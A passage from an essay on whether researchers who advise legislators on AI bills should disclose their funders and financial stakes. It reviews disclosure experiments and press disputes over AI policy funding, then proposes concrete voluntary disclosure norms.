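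The Massachusetts result is the best evidence that publication can change what professionals do, but it is hard to say whether their decisions improved. If doctors had only stopped favoring the companies that paid them, they would probably have switched some patients to generics. Instead, they prescribed fewer brand-name drugs and fewer generics. Some patients may have gone without drugs they needed, or avoided unnecessary ones.

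The changes in payments suggest that publication deters people with minor ties more than people with valuable ones. A similar rule for AI advisers might lead a professor to refuse a paid trip from an AI company but not affect someone with a large shareholding. Cain adds that people will go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure requirement. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, for example, an institute could divide its calls among several researchers so that none reaches the 20 percent threshold.

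None of these laws covers a conversation in which the adviser herself mentions a conflict of interest, so they are better evidence about public registers than about what a researcher should say at the start of a call.

### How much applies to a legislative office

These experiments give good reason to doubt that disclosure alone will improve a researcher's advice, but much weaker reason to expect that it will make her advice to Congress worse. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility with legislative aides and the people who advise them.

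The financial incentive is usually weaker than in the laboratory. The coin-jar advisers earned more for every extra 50 cents of error, up to a limit, whereas an institute's researcher normally earns the same salary whichever clause the senator supports. She may also believe everything she says, in which case she has little guilt that disclosure could relieve. But even a sincere adviser can exaggerate strategically. If she thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance and expects the aide to halve any number she gives him, she may be tempted to say 20 percent. An aide who doesn't discount it will then believe the danger is twice as likely as she does.

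Reputation should restrain an adviser more than it restrained the students, because she will probably want the office to call again and aides talk to one another. But Deck and Tracy's investors learned roughly how good the advice was after every round, and an aide seldom does. He can check her facts, but if no accident happens, he can't check whether a stricter testing rule would have prevented one. An adviser could therefore earn a good reputation through accurate facts and still exaggerate in her forecasts without an aide noticing.

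Aides can compare advisers more easily than most patients or house buyers can. Sah and colleagues argue that people with easy access to several opinions are more likely to notice which advisers have conflicts of interest and to follow the others. Comparing opinions helps only if they are independent, and two institutes may share a funder. A lobbyist for an AI company would certainly disagree with both institutes, but she also has a conflict of interest.

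Cain expects disclosure to help "savvy repeat players" who know how much to discount the advice, including managers in government agencies. A committee aide who has dealt with the same institutes for years might qualify, but a new legislative assistant with five other subjects to cover probably wouldn't.

The pressure to comply is probably weaker in a legislative office than in the lottery experiments, because aides turn people down all the time and usually decide what to recommend after the call has ended. But the choosers in the experiments gave up their own prizes to please a stranger. An aide who accepts a weak amendment to avoid an awkward conversation loses nothing himself, because the harm falls on the people the law affects.

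## What the record of AI policy disputes shows

No experiment has tested disclosure on AI advisers and legislative aides, but the press has covered several disputes over who pays AI advisers and what they own. Opponents used an adviser's funding or shares to attack the advice, sometimes even when the information was already public. None of the coverage proved that a financial tie had changed a bill. Publicity did lead one researcher to give up his shares in a company and, in another case, led a company to agree to rewrite part of a draft bill.

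### The Horizon fellowships

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, according to the article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

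Some of the fellows worked for senators who were shaping AI law. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, had a fellow who came to Congress straight from OpenAI.

Outsiders could already find much of this online. Horizon's website listed placements and the OpenAI fellow's previous job, and Open Philanthropy had written on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation." Politico mainly connected the fellows to their funder, and the funder to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its main donor Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of its program officers sat on Anthropic's board. Someone who met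 a fellow in a Senate office would have had to look in several places to learn this.

Open Philanthropy would not tell the reporter how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when the reporter asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

The critics wanted different things. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. Disclosure would satisfy Skaggs, but Stretton would still object if a fellow named her funder in every meeting and then drafted an AI bill.

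Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected more to the ideas than to the money. She feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from present harms such as biased AI systems, and that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies most.

Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in screening, training or placement, and denied that money motivated it or its grantees. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks." In the same document, Open Philanthropy said the program valued ideological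 diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. The document suggests that an interest in catastrophic risk helped applicants at the start, but it doesn't prove that anyone rejected skeptics. A program can also end up with like-minded fellows without screening anyone, if most applicants already share its funder's concerns.

Politico did not show that a fellow had changed a bill. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. At least two fellows had access to a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, but their attendance does not show that they had influence.

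The claim became stronger as others repeated it. A few days later, Lazzaro summarized the article for Fortune and wrote that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy." She also noted that five of the largest technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 23 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first fellows, though a fellow working in an office for a year may well have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist who visits it.

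### A fellow in Senator Banks's office

Two years later, the same questions came up about a specific bill. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defense bill. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) noted that many effective altruists favor limits on chip exports to China. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and Moskovitz has publicly identified with it.

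Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, so the only evidence of influence is the sequence of events. The office hosted the fellow, wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's links to China, and then produced the bill. But many people who worry about China's military also support export controls, so Banks could easily have introduced the same bill without a fellow. Dated drafts showing who wrote which clause would be much better evidence.

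Horizon again replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs each fellow's work. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This split makes it hard to call the program partisan, but members of both parties can favor export controls. A source close to Horizon, whose impression came from socializing with fellows, said they held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. Better evidence is that some fellows had published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing heavy regulation.

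The Washington Examiner also reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That same year, Zwetsloot did not tell Politico how much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Some of the newspaper's other material came from Horizon's own published profiles, which described one fellow as "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another as researching them at the Commerce Department. A real drawback of publishing more about fellows' work is that it gives critics more to quote.

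### SB 1047 and the stake in Gray Swan

In California, critics accused an adviser of having a personal financial interest in SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models. Three outside groups officially co-sponsored the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported it, they were the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. The Center took part through a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

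The sponsors' role was public, but people disagreed about how large it was. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Wiener had approached the groups for help developing his idea. Calvin said they "provided technical advising" and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Gorrell (2024) argued in Pirate Wires that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name." Both could be partly right, because a legislator can make every final decision about text that someone else drafted.

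Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, testified for the bill on July 2. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes AI security tools and was then working out of public view. Gray Swan announced its launch on July 16 and listed him on its website as co-founder and chief strategy advisor. The public record does not seem to show whether he had already told Wiener's staff about his stake. A founder may have business reasons to keep an unannounced company secret from the public but can still tell a legislator's office in confidence.

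Critics saw a conflict of interest because the bill required outside audits of large models. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer these audits, which he said would resemble those done by accounting firms and check whether a company had followed its own procedures. Gorrell argued that the auditors would still need data, which developers could collect with a tool like Gray Swan's. Pirate Wires later corrected a claim in Gorrell's article that the bill would let a new state agency choose the auditors.

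Gray Swan (2024) responded on July 25 that it took no position on the bill and would never be "an AI compliance auditing company." It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Outsiders had no good way to check the company's promises about its future products. Giving up the shares was more convincing, because Hendrycks would no longer profit as an owner if the company changed its plans. Astral Codex Ten valued the shares at about $20 million, but that figure comes from an admirer of Hendrycks.

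This is the clearest case of publicity removing a conflict of interest. It fits the experiments in which disclosure led people to avoid conflicts when they could. Timing also matters. If Hendrycks had announced the stake or given it up before he testified, critics could not have portrayed it as something they had discovered.

The dispute's effect on the bill is much less clear. The legislature passed SB 1047 after the stake became public, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Fortune (2024) describes strong opposition from the investor Marc Andreessen, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others who feared that the bill would hold back innovation. Those objections did not depend on Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. Some opponents also had financial interests; Andreessen's venture capital firm, for example, invests heavily in AI.

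### The September 2026 reports on Anthropic's allies

In September 2026, critics made a similar argument about much of the AI safety field. In a post on X, Bass (2026) urged Congress to investigate what he called the "Anthropic Network." He claimed that Good Ventures held Anthropic stock whose value had risen from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion. He argued that METR, which evaluates AI models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, depended on that money and therefore on Anthropic's success. Three days later, Crozier reported in the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic were backing groups that warn about AI's dangers.

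The financial connection was already known. Forbes had reported the $500 million stake in 2025, and many of the groups' grants were public. Bass added a much higher valuation of the stake and a theory about how the money affects behavior. METR's policy of taking no money from AI companies or their executives doesn't fully answer his charge, because it can leave in place an indirect tie through the shares a funder owns.

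But the tie doesn't justify Bass's statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll." There was soon a counterexample to his stronger claim that organizations with this funding cannot act against Anthropic's interests. In October, Transformer, a publication whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, ran *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), which accused the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. One critical article doesn't rule out subtler effects, such as a researcher choosing not to study a question that would embarrass a funder.

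Coefficient Giving's chief executive had already denied that the organization was Anthropic's foundation, and in October it promised to keep no financial interest in its own AI investments. The accusations were mostly about public warnings and evaluations of AI models. Bass did not identify a bill that any of the groups had changed through private advice.

A related attack shows how figures about funders can mislead. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post account of a Bull Moose Project report, which said that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion "publicly pledged." The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to charity in general, not to AI safety alone. Pixel Envy called the Post's account deceptive.

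The accusation also predates these reports. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A researcher who recommends strict rules may therefore be accused of helping Anthropic, even if she has no connection to the company.

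### Public First Action's undisclosed donors

Critics could at least name Horizon's main funder, but Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that supports AI regulation and spends money on elections, does not have to publish its donors' names. *AI’s bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, Pigman's article for AFP, reported a major donation to the group from Anthropic. The donation highlighted Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI because the group competes with an OpenAI-backed organization.

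Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses "dark money" for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. The Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterms. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but has to disclose its donors.) The Center wants stronger transparency rules for all of them.

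No published evidence seems to link an anonymous donor to advice on a particular bill, but the secrecy could still affect informal advice. Suppose an institute's largest donor also gives anonymously to a group that helped elect a senator. When the institute's researcher calls the senator's office, neither she nor the aide may know that the same person funded both organizations, so she may be unable to disclose the connection.

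Political spending can also affect how a congressional office interprets advice from a researcher at an AI company. OpenAI employees have argued that people should judge the company by its own public positions, not by those of Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI executives help fund. But Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the super PAC wants, according to the newsletter Obsolete. This is only one person's impression, but if he is right, an OpenAI safety researcher may need to tell an aide who employs her and whom she does not speak for.

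### What companies' lobbying reports reveal

AI companies report much more lobbying than they did a few years ago. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Together they spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Their total for the first half of the year was about $5.8 million, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

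| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

The second-quarter figures for Meta, Google and OpenAI come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Anthropic's is the rest of the $3.17 million. In the third quarter, Meta again spent the most of any large technology company, $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). AI companies' spending spiked that quarter as both parties criticized the industry and new regulation looked more likely, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

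The advocacy group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists reported working on AI in 2025. Most of them represented corporate interests, according to *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). The count gives a lobbyist who mentions AI once among many subjects the same weight as one who works on nothing else, so it doesn't show that a quarter of all lobbying is about AI.

Lobbying reports are most useful for comparing spending and seeing which subjects a company lobbies on. OpenAI's second-quarter report covered copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. Meta's covered online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other issues. The reports often list bill numbers too, but they don't necessarily show whether the company supported a bill or what changes it wanted.

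Researchers who stay below the 20 percent threshold are even harder to find in these reports. Suppose an Anthropic scientist spent 40 hours in the second quarter preparing for and holding calls with congressional aides. Even at $500 an hour, her time would cost $20,000, or about 1 percent of the company's reported total. Nobody could detect her work from that total, although her explanation of a safety test might have shaped a clause in a bill.

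### Two confidential proposals

Two private proposals for AI laws, one from a researcher at a nonprofit and the other from an AI company, became public only because someone leaked them.

In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the nonprofit research institute RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and that it was "not a RAND report." He asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet." Politico reported the email in its 2023 article on Open Philanthropy.

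Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million that month to study AI risks, and gave it another $10 million in May for biosecurity work. In September, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. RAND confirmed the email but said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. It also said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic.

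The email shows that advice can circulate widely in Congress without the public knowing about it. It doesn't show what Alstott told the 40 aides about RAND's funders, so it doesn't prove a failure to disclose them. Wanting to keep an unfinished draft private is reasonable, but a draft that 40 aides have read can influence a bill, and people who opposed licensing had no chance to reply to this one.

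Alstott later testified publicly to a Senate subcommittee about AI risks. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley also proposed licensing that year. Their proposal is weak evidence that the private plan had an effect, because others were promoting the same idea, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had urged Congress to license advanced AI.

In October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which company representatives had been showing to legislators. Politico cited three people with knowledge of the effort, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would first have to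 persuade a federal judge.

Anthropic did not deny that the draft was its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill reflected published proposals the company had been promoting to federal and state legislators since June. A week before the leak, Forlini had reported Anthropic's plan to advise presidential candidates. The company was therefore open about seeking influence and its general aims, but not about the text it wanted Congress to adopt.

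Experts quickly found problems in that text. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that because the draft set no licensing requirements for evaluators, they would compete to offer AI companies the easiest and cheapest audits. Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objected to a clause on preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. According to Hashim, Calvin thought the clause would probably make it harder for courts to restrict a dangerous model than it was under existing law. Critics also considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

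*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic said its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it. This is the best evidence in these cases that publicity changed a proposed law, though the proposal was a company's draft, not a bill before Congress.

The offices that received the draft presumably knew it came from Anthropic, so disclosing the adviser's employer would not have produced the same result. Outsiders could criticize the draft only because they could read it. An office that worries about one-sided advice may therefore learn more by showing a proposal to other experts than by asking its author about funding.

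Reports on the draft mention only Anthropic's "representatives," so it is unclear whether any of its researchers took part. Alstott's plan is still the closer match to informal advice from an institutional researcher. No case of an AI company's scientist privately advising a legislator on a bill seems to be as well documented.

### Why some advice becomes news

Each of these disputes reached the public because someone objected, leaked a document or went looking for a connection. An aide who learns who funds an adviser, takes it into account and keeps working on the bill has no reason to call a reporter. Advice on an obscure amendment is also unlikely to make the news, even if the adviser owns shares in a company that would benefit. The press therefore hears mostly about famous bills, rich funders and advisers with determined opponents.

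The cases that reporters expose cannot show how often researchers advise legislators without disclosing their interests. If 1,000 researchers advised Congress in a year and reporters exposed five who kept quiet about a funder, the true number could be five or 500. Tracking the number of news stories over time would not help much, because a rise could mean that more advisers were hiding their interests or just that more reporters were looking.

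The cases also can't show what earlier disclosure would have achieved. Horizon had published its fellows' placements, and critics attacked it anyway. The legislature passed SB 1047 after Hendrycks's stake became public. To learn whether disclosure affects legislation, researchers would need to compare similar bills or offices that differed in what advisers had disclosed, but these disputes differ in almost every other way too.

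A survey could estimate how often advisers fail to mention their funders. Researchers would choose congressional offices at random and ask aides to log every outside conversation about AI for a month, including what the adviser said about her employer and funders. They would compare the logs with public records. With 200 conversations, they could estimate the share in which the adviser did not mention a major funder to within about 7 percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if a few advisers accounted for most of the conversations.

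## Norms for AI policy advice, with their costs and objections

A researcher can comply with lobbying and tax law without telling a Senate aide who funds the researcher's work. The eight voluntary norms in the table would close much of this disclosure gap if advisers and their employers adopted them. No AI safety organization seems to have published a code for its staff's conversations with legislators, so most of the precedents come from economics journals, science advice and foreign policy think tanks.

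| Norm | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Name your employer, its main funders and any AI shares at the first contact, before anyone asks | Fairness to officials |
| Repeat this on memos and draft text | Fairness to officials |
| Say whether a funder or employer saw the advice or could change it | Experiments on readers |
| Separate technical explanation from recommendation | Analogy with tax law and medical research |
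| Say whether you speak for yourself or your employer | Fairness to officials |
| Name serious experts who disagree | Analogy with expert committees |
| As an institution, publish your funders and a regular summary of legislative contacts | Analogy with think tank codes and lobbying reports |
| Step aside when disclosure isn't enough | Analogy with expert committees, with some support from experiments |

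The fairness argument for disclosure is that an aide has to answer to a legislator for the advice he passes on, and the adviser knows things about her own interests that he would want to know but can't easily find out. This argument holds even if disclosure doesn't make his judgments more accurate. Experiments have yet to test whether it does so for legislative aides.

### The first call

Suppose the researcher in the hypothetical case works for the Example Institute, which gets most of its money from the Sample Foundation, and the foundation's founder owns shares in Acme AI. On her first call to the Senate office, she could say:

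> "I'm a researcher at the Example Institute, and I'm speaking for the institute today. Most of our money comes from the Sample Foundation, whose founder owns shares in Acme AI, so this bill could affect his wealth. I own no AI shares myself, and nobody at the foundation has seen or can change what I tell you."

This takes less than half a minute. The first sentence also names her client, which federal law requires only if the aide asks.

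Experiments have found two problems that this wording takes into account. Listeners can mistake a financial tie for a sign of expertise, so she explains how the bill could affect the shares. People also felt pressure to help an adviser who told them what she stood to gain, but less so when a written note disclosed the conflict or when they decided after the adviser had left. The researcher should therefore put the same three sentences in the email that arranges the call, and not press the aide for a commitment during the call. She also shouldn't offer to introduce him to the founder, because the prospect of meeting a rich donor could win her access that her advice doesn't deserve.

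The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, engineering and medicine, already require members of oversight boards to tell their colleagues about relevant ties when the board begins considering a matter (*Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). The stated purpose is to let the others take those ties into account when they weigh the member's views.

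An adviser needs a threshold for which funders to mention. The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* asks authors in its journals to name every interested party that gave them at least $10,000 in the past three years. That works in print, but an institute with an $8 million budget could have dozens of donors above that amount, too many to list in a phone call. On a call, it seems enough to name any funder that provides at least 10 percent of the employer's budget or that paid for the work under discussion, though the exact percentage is a matter of judgment.

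The National Academies have a workable rule for the adviser's own shares. They ignore diversified mutual funds and any financial asset worth less than $15,000. Without the exception for funds, almost anyone with a retirement account would have to declare AI shares.

A funder's shares are harder to disclose because a researcher can't inspect a billionaire's portfolio. She should say what she knows and what is already public. These shares are worth mentioning because much of the field's future money may depend on them. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a possible $40 billion a year in giving to two AI companies' stock market listings.

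The best reason to doubt this norm is the coin-jar experiment, in which advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict. An adviser could guard against that by writing down her main estimates before the call. If she has written down her estimate of a risk as 10 percent, she will find it harder to say 20 to allow for the aide halving it. Nobody seems to have tested this precaution, but it takes little effort.

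### The memo header

An aide may forward a memo to someone who never heard the call, so the memo has to include the disclosure too. The researcher's header could look like this:

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| From | Her name, researcher at the Example Institute, writing for the institute |
| Funding | The Sample Foundation provides most of the institute's budget. Its founder owns shares in Acme AI, which this bill would regulate |
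| Author's interests | No AI shares and no paid work for AI companies |
| Review | Two colleagues commented on this memo. No funder saw it or could change it |
| Contents | Pages 1–3 explain the draft bill. Page 4 recommends a change |
| Public position | The author has argued for mandatory testing since 2024 (with a link) |
| Another view | Name and email of an economist who thinks the testing rule would favor large developers |
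| Forwarding | Please keep this header with the memo |

Expert bodies already publish statements like this. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* states that committee members' relevant relationships will appear in any publication from the committee's work. The National Academy of Medicine's *Biases and Relevant Conflicts of Interest* gives most experts' declarations in a line or two. One expert lists a venture capital partnership and two consulting jobs, while several declare no relevant interests. Another mentions his post at the OECD, an international organization, and adds that he "sees no conflict." An adviser should leave out that kind of reassurance and let the reader decide whether there is a conflict.

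Professional codes differ on whether to disclose opinions. According to the AEA's *Disclosure Examples*, an author who writes about family planning doesn't have to disclose her religious beliefs. But an author who writes about tax rates must disclose money from a foundation with a pro-market ideology, even if the foundation didn't pay for the paper. The National Academies go further and ask for public statements from the past five years, including social media posts, that take a position on an issue central to a committee's work.

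The Academies' approach suits AI policy better because many advisers have a professional or ideological stake that a list of funders would miss. It also doesn't require advisers to disclose private beliefs. A researcher who has written dozens of articles about AI risk can link to one or two typical ones.

Writing the first header may take half an hour, and reusing it takes a minute or two. Its main weakness is that it gets lost when text is copied. If the aide pastes a suggested definition into a bill, colleagues who read the bill won't see the header. The aide will at least have seen who wrote the definition, and the office will have a copy if someone asks later.

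### Who could change the advice

An adviser should say whether a funder or employer read the advice in advance and whether they could have changed it. This norm has the strongest experimental support. In the survey of economists and the public, trust fell most when a company could review a paper and control which findings became public.

The AEA requires authors to disclose whether another party had the right to review a paper before they circulated it. In an article about their survey, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues argue that journals should go further and refuse papers if a data provider keeps a right of review or approval beyond what confidentiality requires.

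A report on military drones shows why this information matters. According to the Quincy Institute's *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector*, the United Arab Emirates gave the Center for a New American Security $250,000 in 2016 for work that included a study of drone exports. The UAE's ambassador saw a draft the following February and wrote to the think tank's president that it would "help push the debate in the right direction." The public report then recommended exporting military drones to the UAE and other countries. The think tank's experts may have already held this view, and the email doesn't prove that the UAE changed the report. But an aide who knew that the funder had read a draft would have had good reason to seek a second opinion.

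An honest researcher at an AI company will often have to say that her employer could change her advice. She might disclose that the company's policy team read her memo and cut a section. This makes the memo look less independent, but that impression is accurate.

A funder can also influence advice without seeing it. If one foundation pays most of an institute's costs, the institute's researchers may avoid conclusions that would annoy the foundation. The hypothetical researcher's statement that nobody at the foundation can change her advice would then be true but misleading. She reduces this problem by mentioning the foundation's share of the budget just before that statement, but she shouldn't go on to call herself independent.

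### Explanations, recommendations and whose view it is

When the researcher moves from describing a bill to giving her opinion of it, she should tell the aide. She could say, "That's how the definition works. Now I'll give my own view of what to change." Tax law makes a similar distinction, so her charity may need to record the two separately anyway.

The distinction also helps the aide decide where to be careful. Judging by research on industry funding in medicine, an adviser's interests probably affect her recommendations more than her answers to factual questions, which the aide can check.

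An adviser who labels her opinions could still steer an aide with facts alone, by describing every weakness of a bill she dislikes and none of its strengths. This risk is one reason for her to give the aide the name of someone who disagrees with her.

She should also say whose opinion she is giving. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized his company's treatment of its critics. He wrote in a personal capacity and called this "possibly a risk to my whole career," according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). An aide who knew only Achiam's job title could have mistaken his view for the company's. If he had said he was speaking personally without mentioning his job, the aide wouldn't have known that the criticism might put his career at risk.

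An adviser who speaks for herself should still name her employer and funders. Many House witnesses have left their employers' funding off disclosure forms on the grounds that they were testifying in a personal capacity, and informal advisers shouldn't copy them.

The Quincy Institute also recommends that think tanks set rules for disclosing political work that staff do in their own time, especially for campaigns. An AI researcher who advises a Senate candidate should mention it to a sitting senator's aide, who may otherwise find out from someone who wants to discredit her.

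### Experts who disagree

The National Academies try to strike a reasonable balance among the relevant points of view when they appoint a committee. An aide who has one afternoon to learn about AI testing can't assemble a committee, but an adviser can refer him to one good critic. For example, the researcher could name an economist who thinks the testing rule would favor the largest developers, and add that the economist gets no money from the Sample Foundation.

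Other experts are useful partly because people who can compare several opinions can more easily notice a biased one. No experiment seems to have tested whether aides decide better when an adviser names her own critics. If possible, the critic should have a different main funder from the adviser, which can be difficult in AI safety because one philanthropic organization supplies so much of the money. A professor without AI grants or an industry engineer may be a better choice than someone at another safety institute.

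An adviser could easily follow this norm in bad faith by naming a critic with weak arguments. She should choose the person whose objections she finds hardest to answer, and describe those objections in terms that person would accept. She also shouldn't imply there is a dispute where there isn't one. If nearly every specialist agrees on how many chips a training run needs, she should tell the aide so instead of searching for an exception.

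The drawback is that the aide may call the critic and be persuaded. Advocates will dislike this most, and a researcher who believes that a bill could prevent a catastrophe has a serious reason to hesitate. But if one call to a critic would end the office's support for the bill, that support probably wouldn't have survived a hearing.

### What institutions should publish

An institute should list its main funders on its website, with the amount each gives. The Quincy Institute describes several ways to do this. The Center for Global Development publishes exact amounts, while the Center for Strategic and International Studies groups its donors into bands, the highest being $500,000 and above. If the hypothetical charity used those bands, a foundation that gave it more than $4 million would appear in the same band as one that gave $500,000. The charity should therefore publish the percentage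 of its budget that comes from each funder providing more than 10 percent of it.

This would not be radical, since most prominent US think tanks already disclose their top funders. But a 2020 report by Ben Freeman, who co-wrote the Quincy paper, found that nearly a quarter of the leading ones disclosed none.

A summary of legislative contacts would go further than most think tank codes. Twice a year, the charity could publish a paragraph such as this:

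> "From January to June, our staff had 60 conversations with legislative staff, mostly about model testing and chip exports. We recommended changes to two public bills. The changes and our reasons are below."

Outsiders would learn from the summary what the charity wanted, which federal lobbying reports usually leave out. It wouldn't name the offices or the researchers. If staff spent three minutes recording each of the 60 conversations and a colleague spent a day compiling the summary, the work would take about 11 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to $1,650, which an institute with an $8 million budget can easily afford.

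Evidence from medicine suggests that disclosure may have only modest effects. When US laws made drug companies' payments to doctors public, some payments fell, but others became larger and went to fewer people. An institute could respond similarly by moving its most sensitive advice to a consultant or an affiliated group that its summary doesn't cover. The institute should therefore count advice it pays others to give and say which affiliates the summary covers.

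### When to step aside

Sometimes an adviser's stake is so large that telling the aide about it isn't enough. The National Academies bar members of oversight boards from decisions that could directly and predictably affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse, partner or dependent child. The bar also covers members who work for an affected organization, advise it for pay or sit on its board. Someone with a weaker tie, such as past service on a company's scientific advisory board, only has to disclose it.

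Advisers to legislators could follow the same approach. A professor who owns $50,000 of Nvidia shares shouldn't recommend a position on a bill about chip exports. She could disclose the shares and explain only how the chips work, sell the shares, or pass the call to a colleague. Experiments suggest that disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict.

The hypothetical researcher doesn't need to step aside, because the shares belong to her funder's founder and she has no stake in the company. Similarly, the Academies don't treat a research grant as a conflict if the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication. But if the foundation could edit her memo, she should present it as the foundation's advice or not send it.

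A strict rule would exclude many of the people who know most about AI. The National Academies have an exception for this situation, which they used for *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023). Four members of that report's committee had conflicts of interest, including the scientist who led IBM Research's work on AI for healthcare. The Academies disclosed the conflicts publicly and explained that they couldn't find equally qualified people without one. Watchdogs already consider the Academies too lenient. POGO (2021) complained that their new conflict policy still let people with potentially problematic interests serve on committees.

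A Senate office could make a similar exception for an engineer at a chip company. But the office itself should decide whether it needs her, as the Academies did with their experts, because an adviser can too easily persuade herself that no one else could do the job. Company scientists who present their recommendations as their employer's don't need an exception, since the aide can see whose interests they represent.

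### Sound arguments and silent rivals

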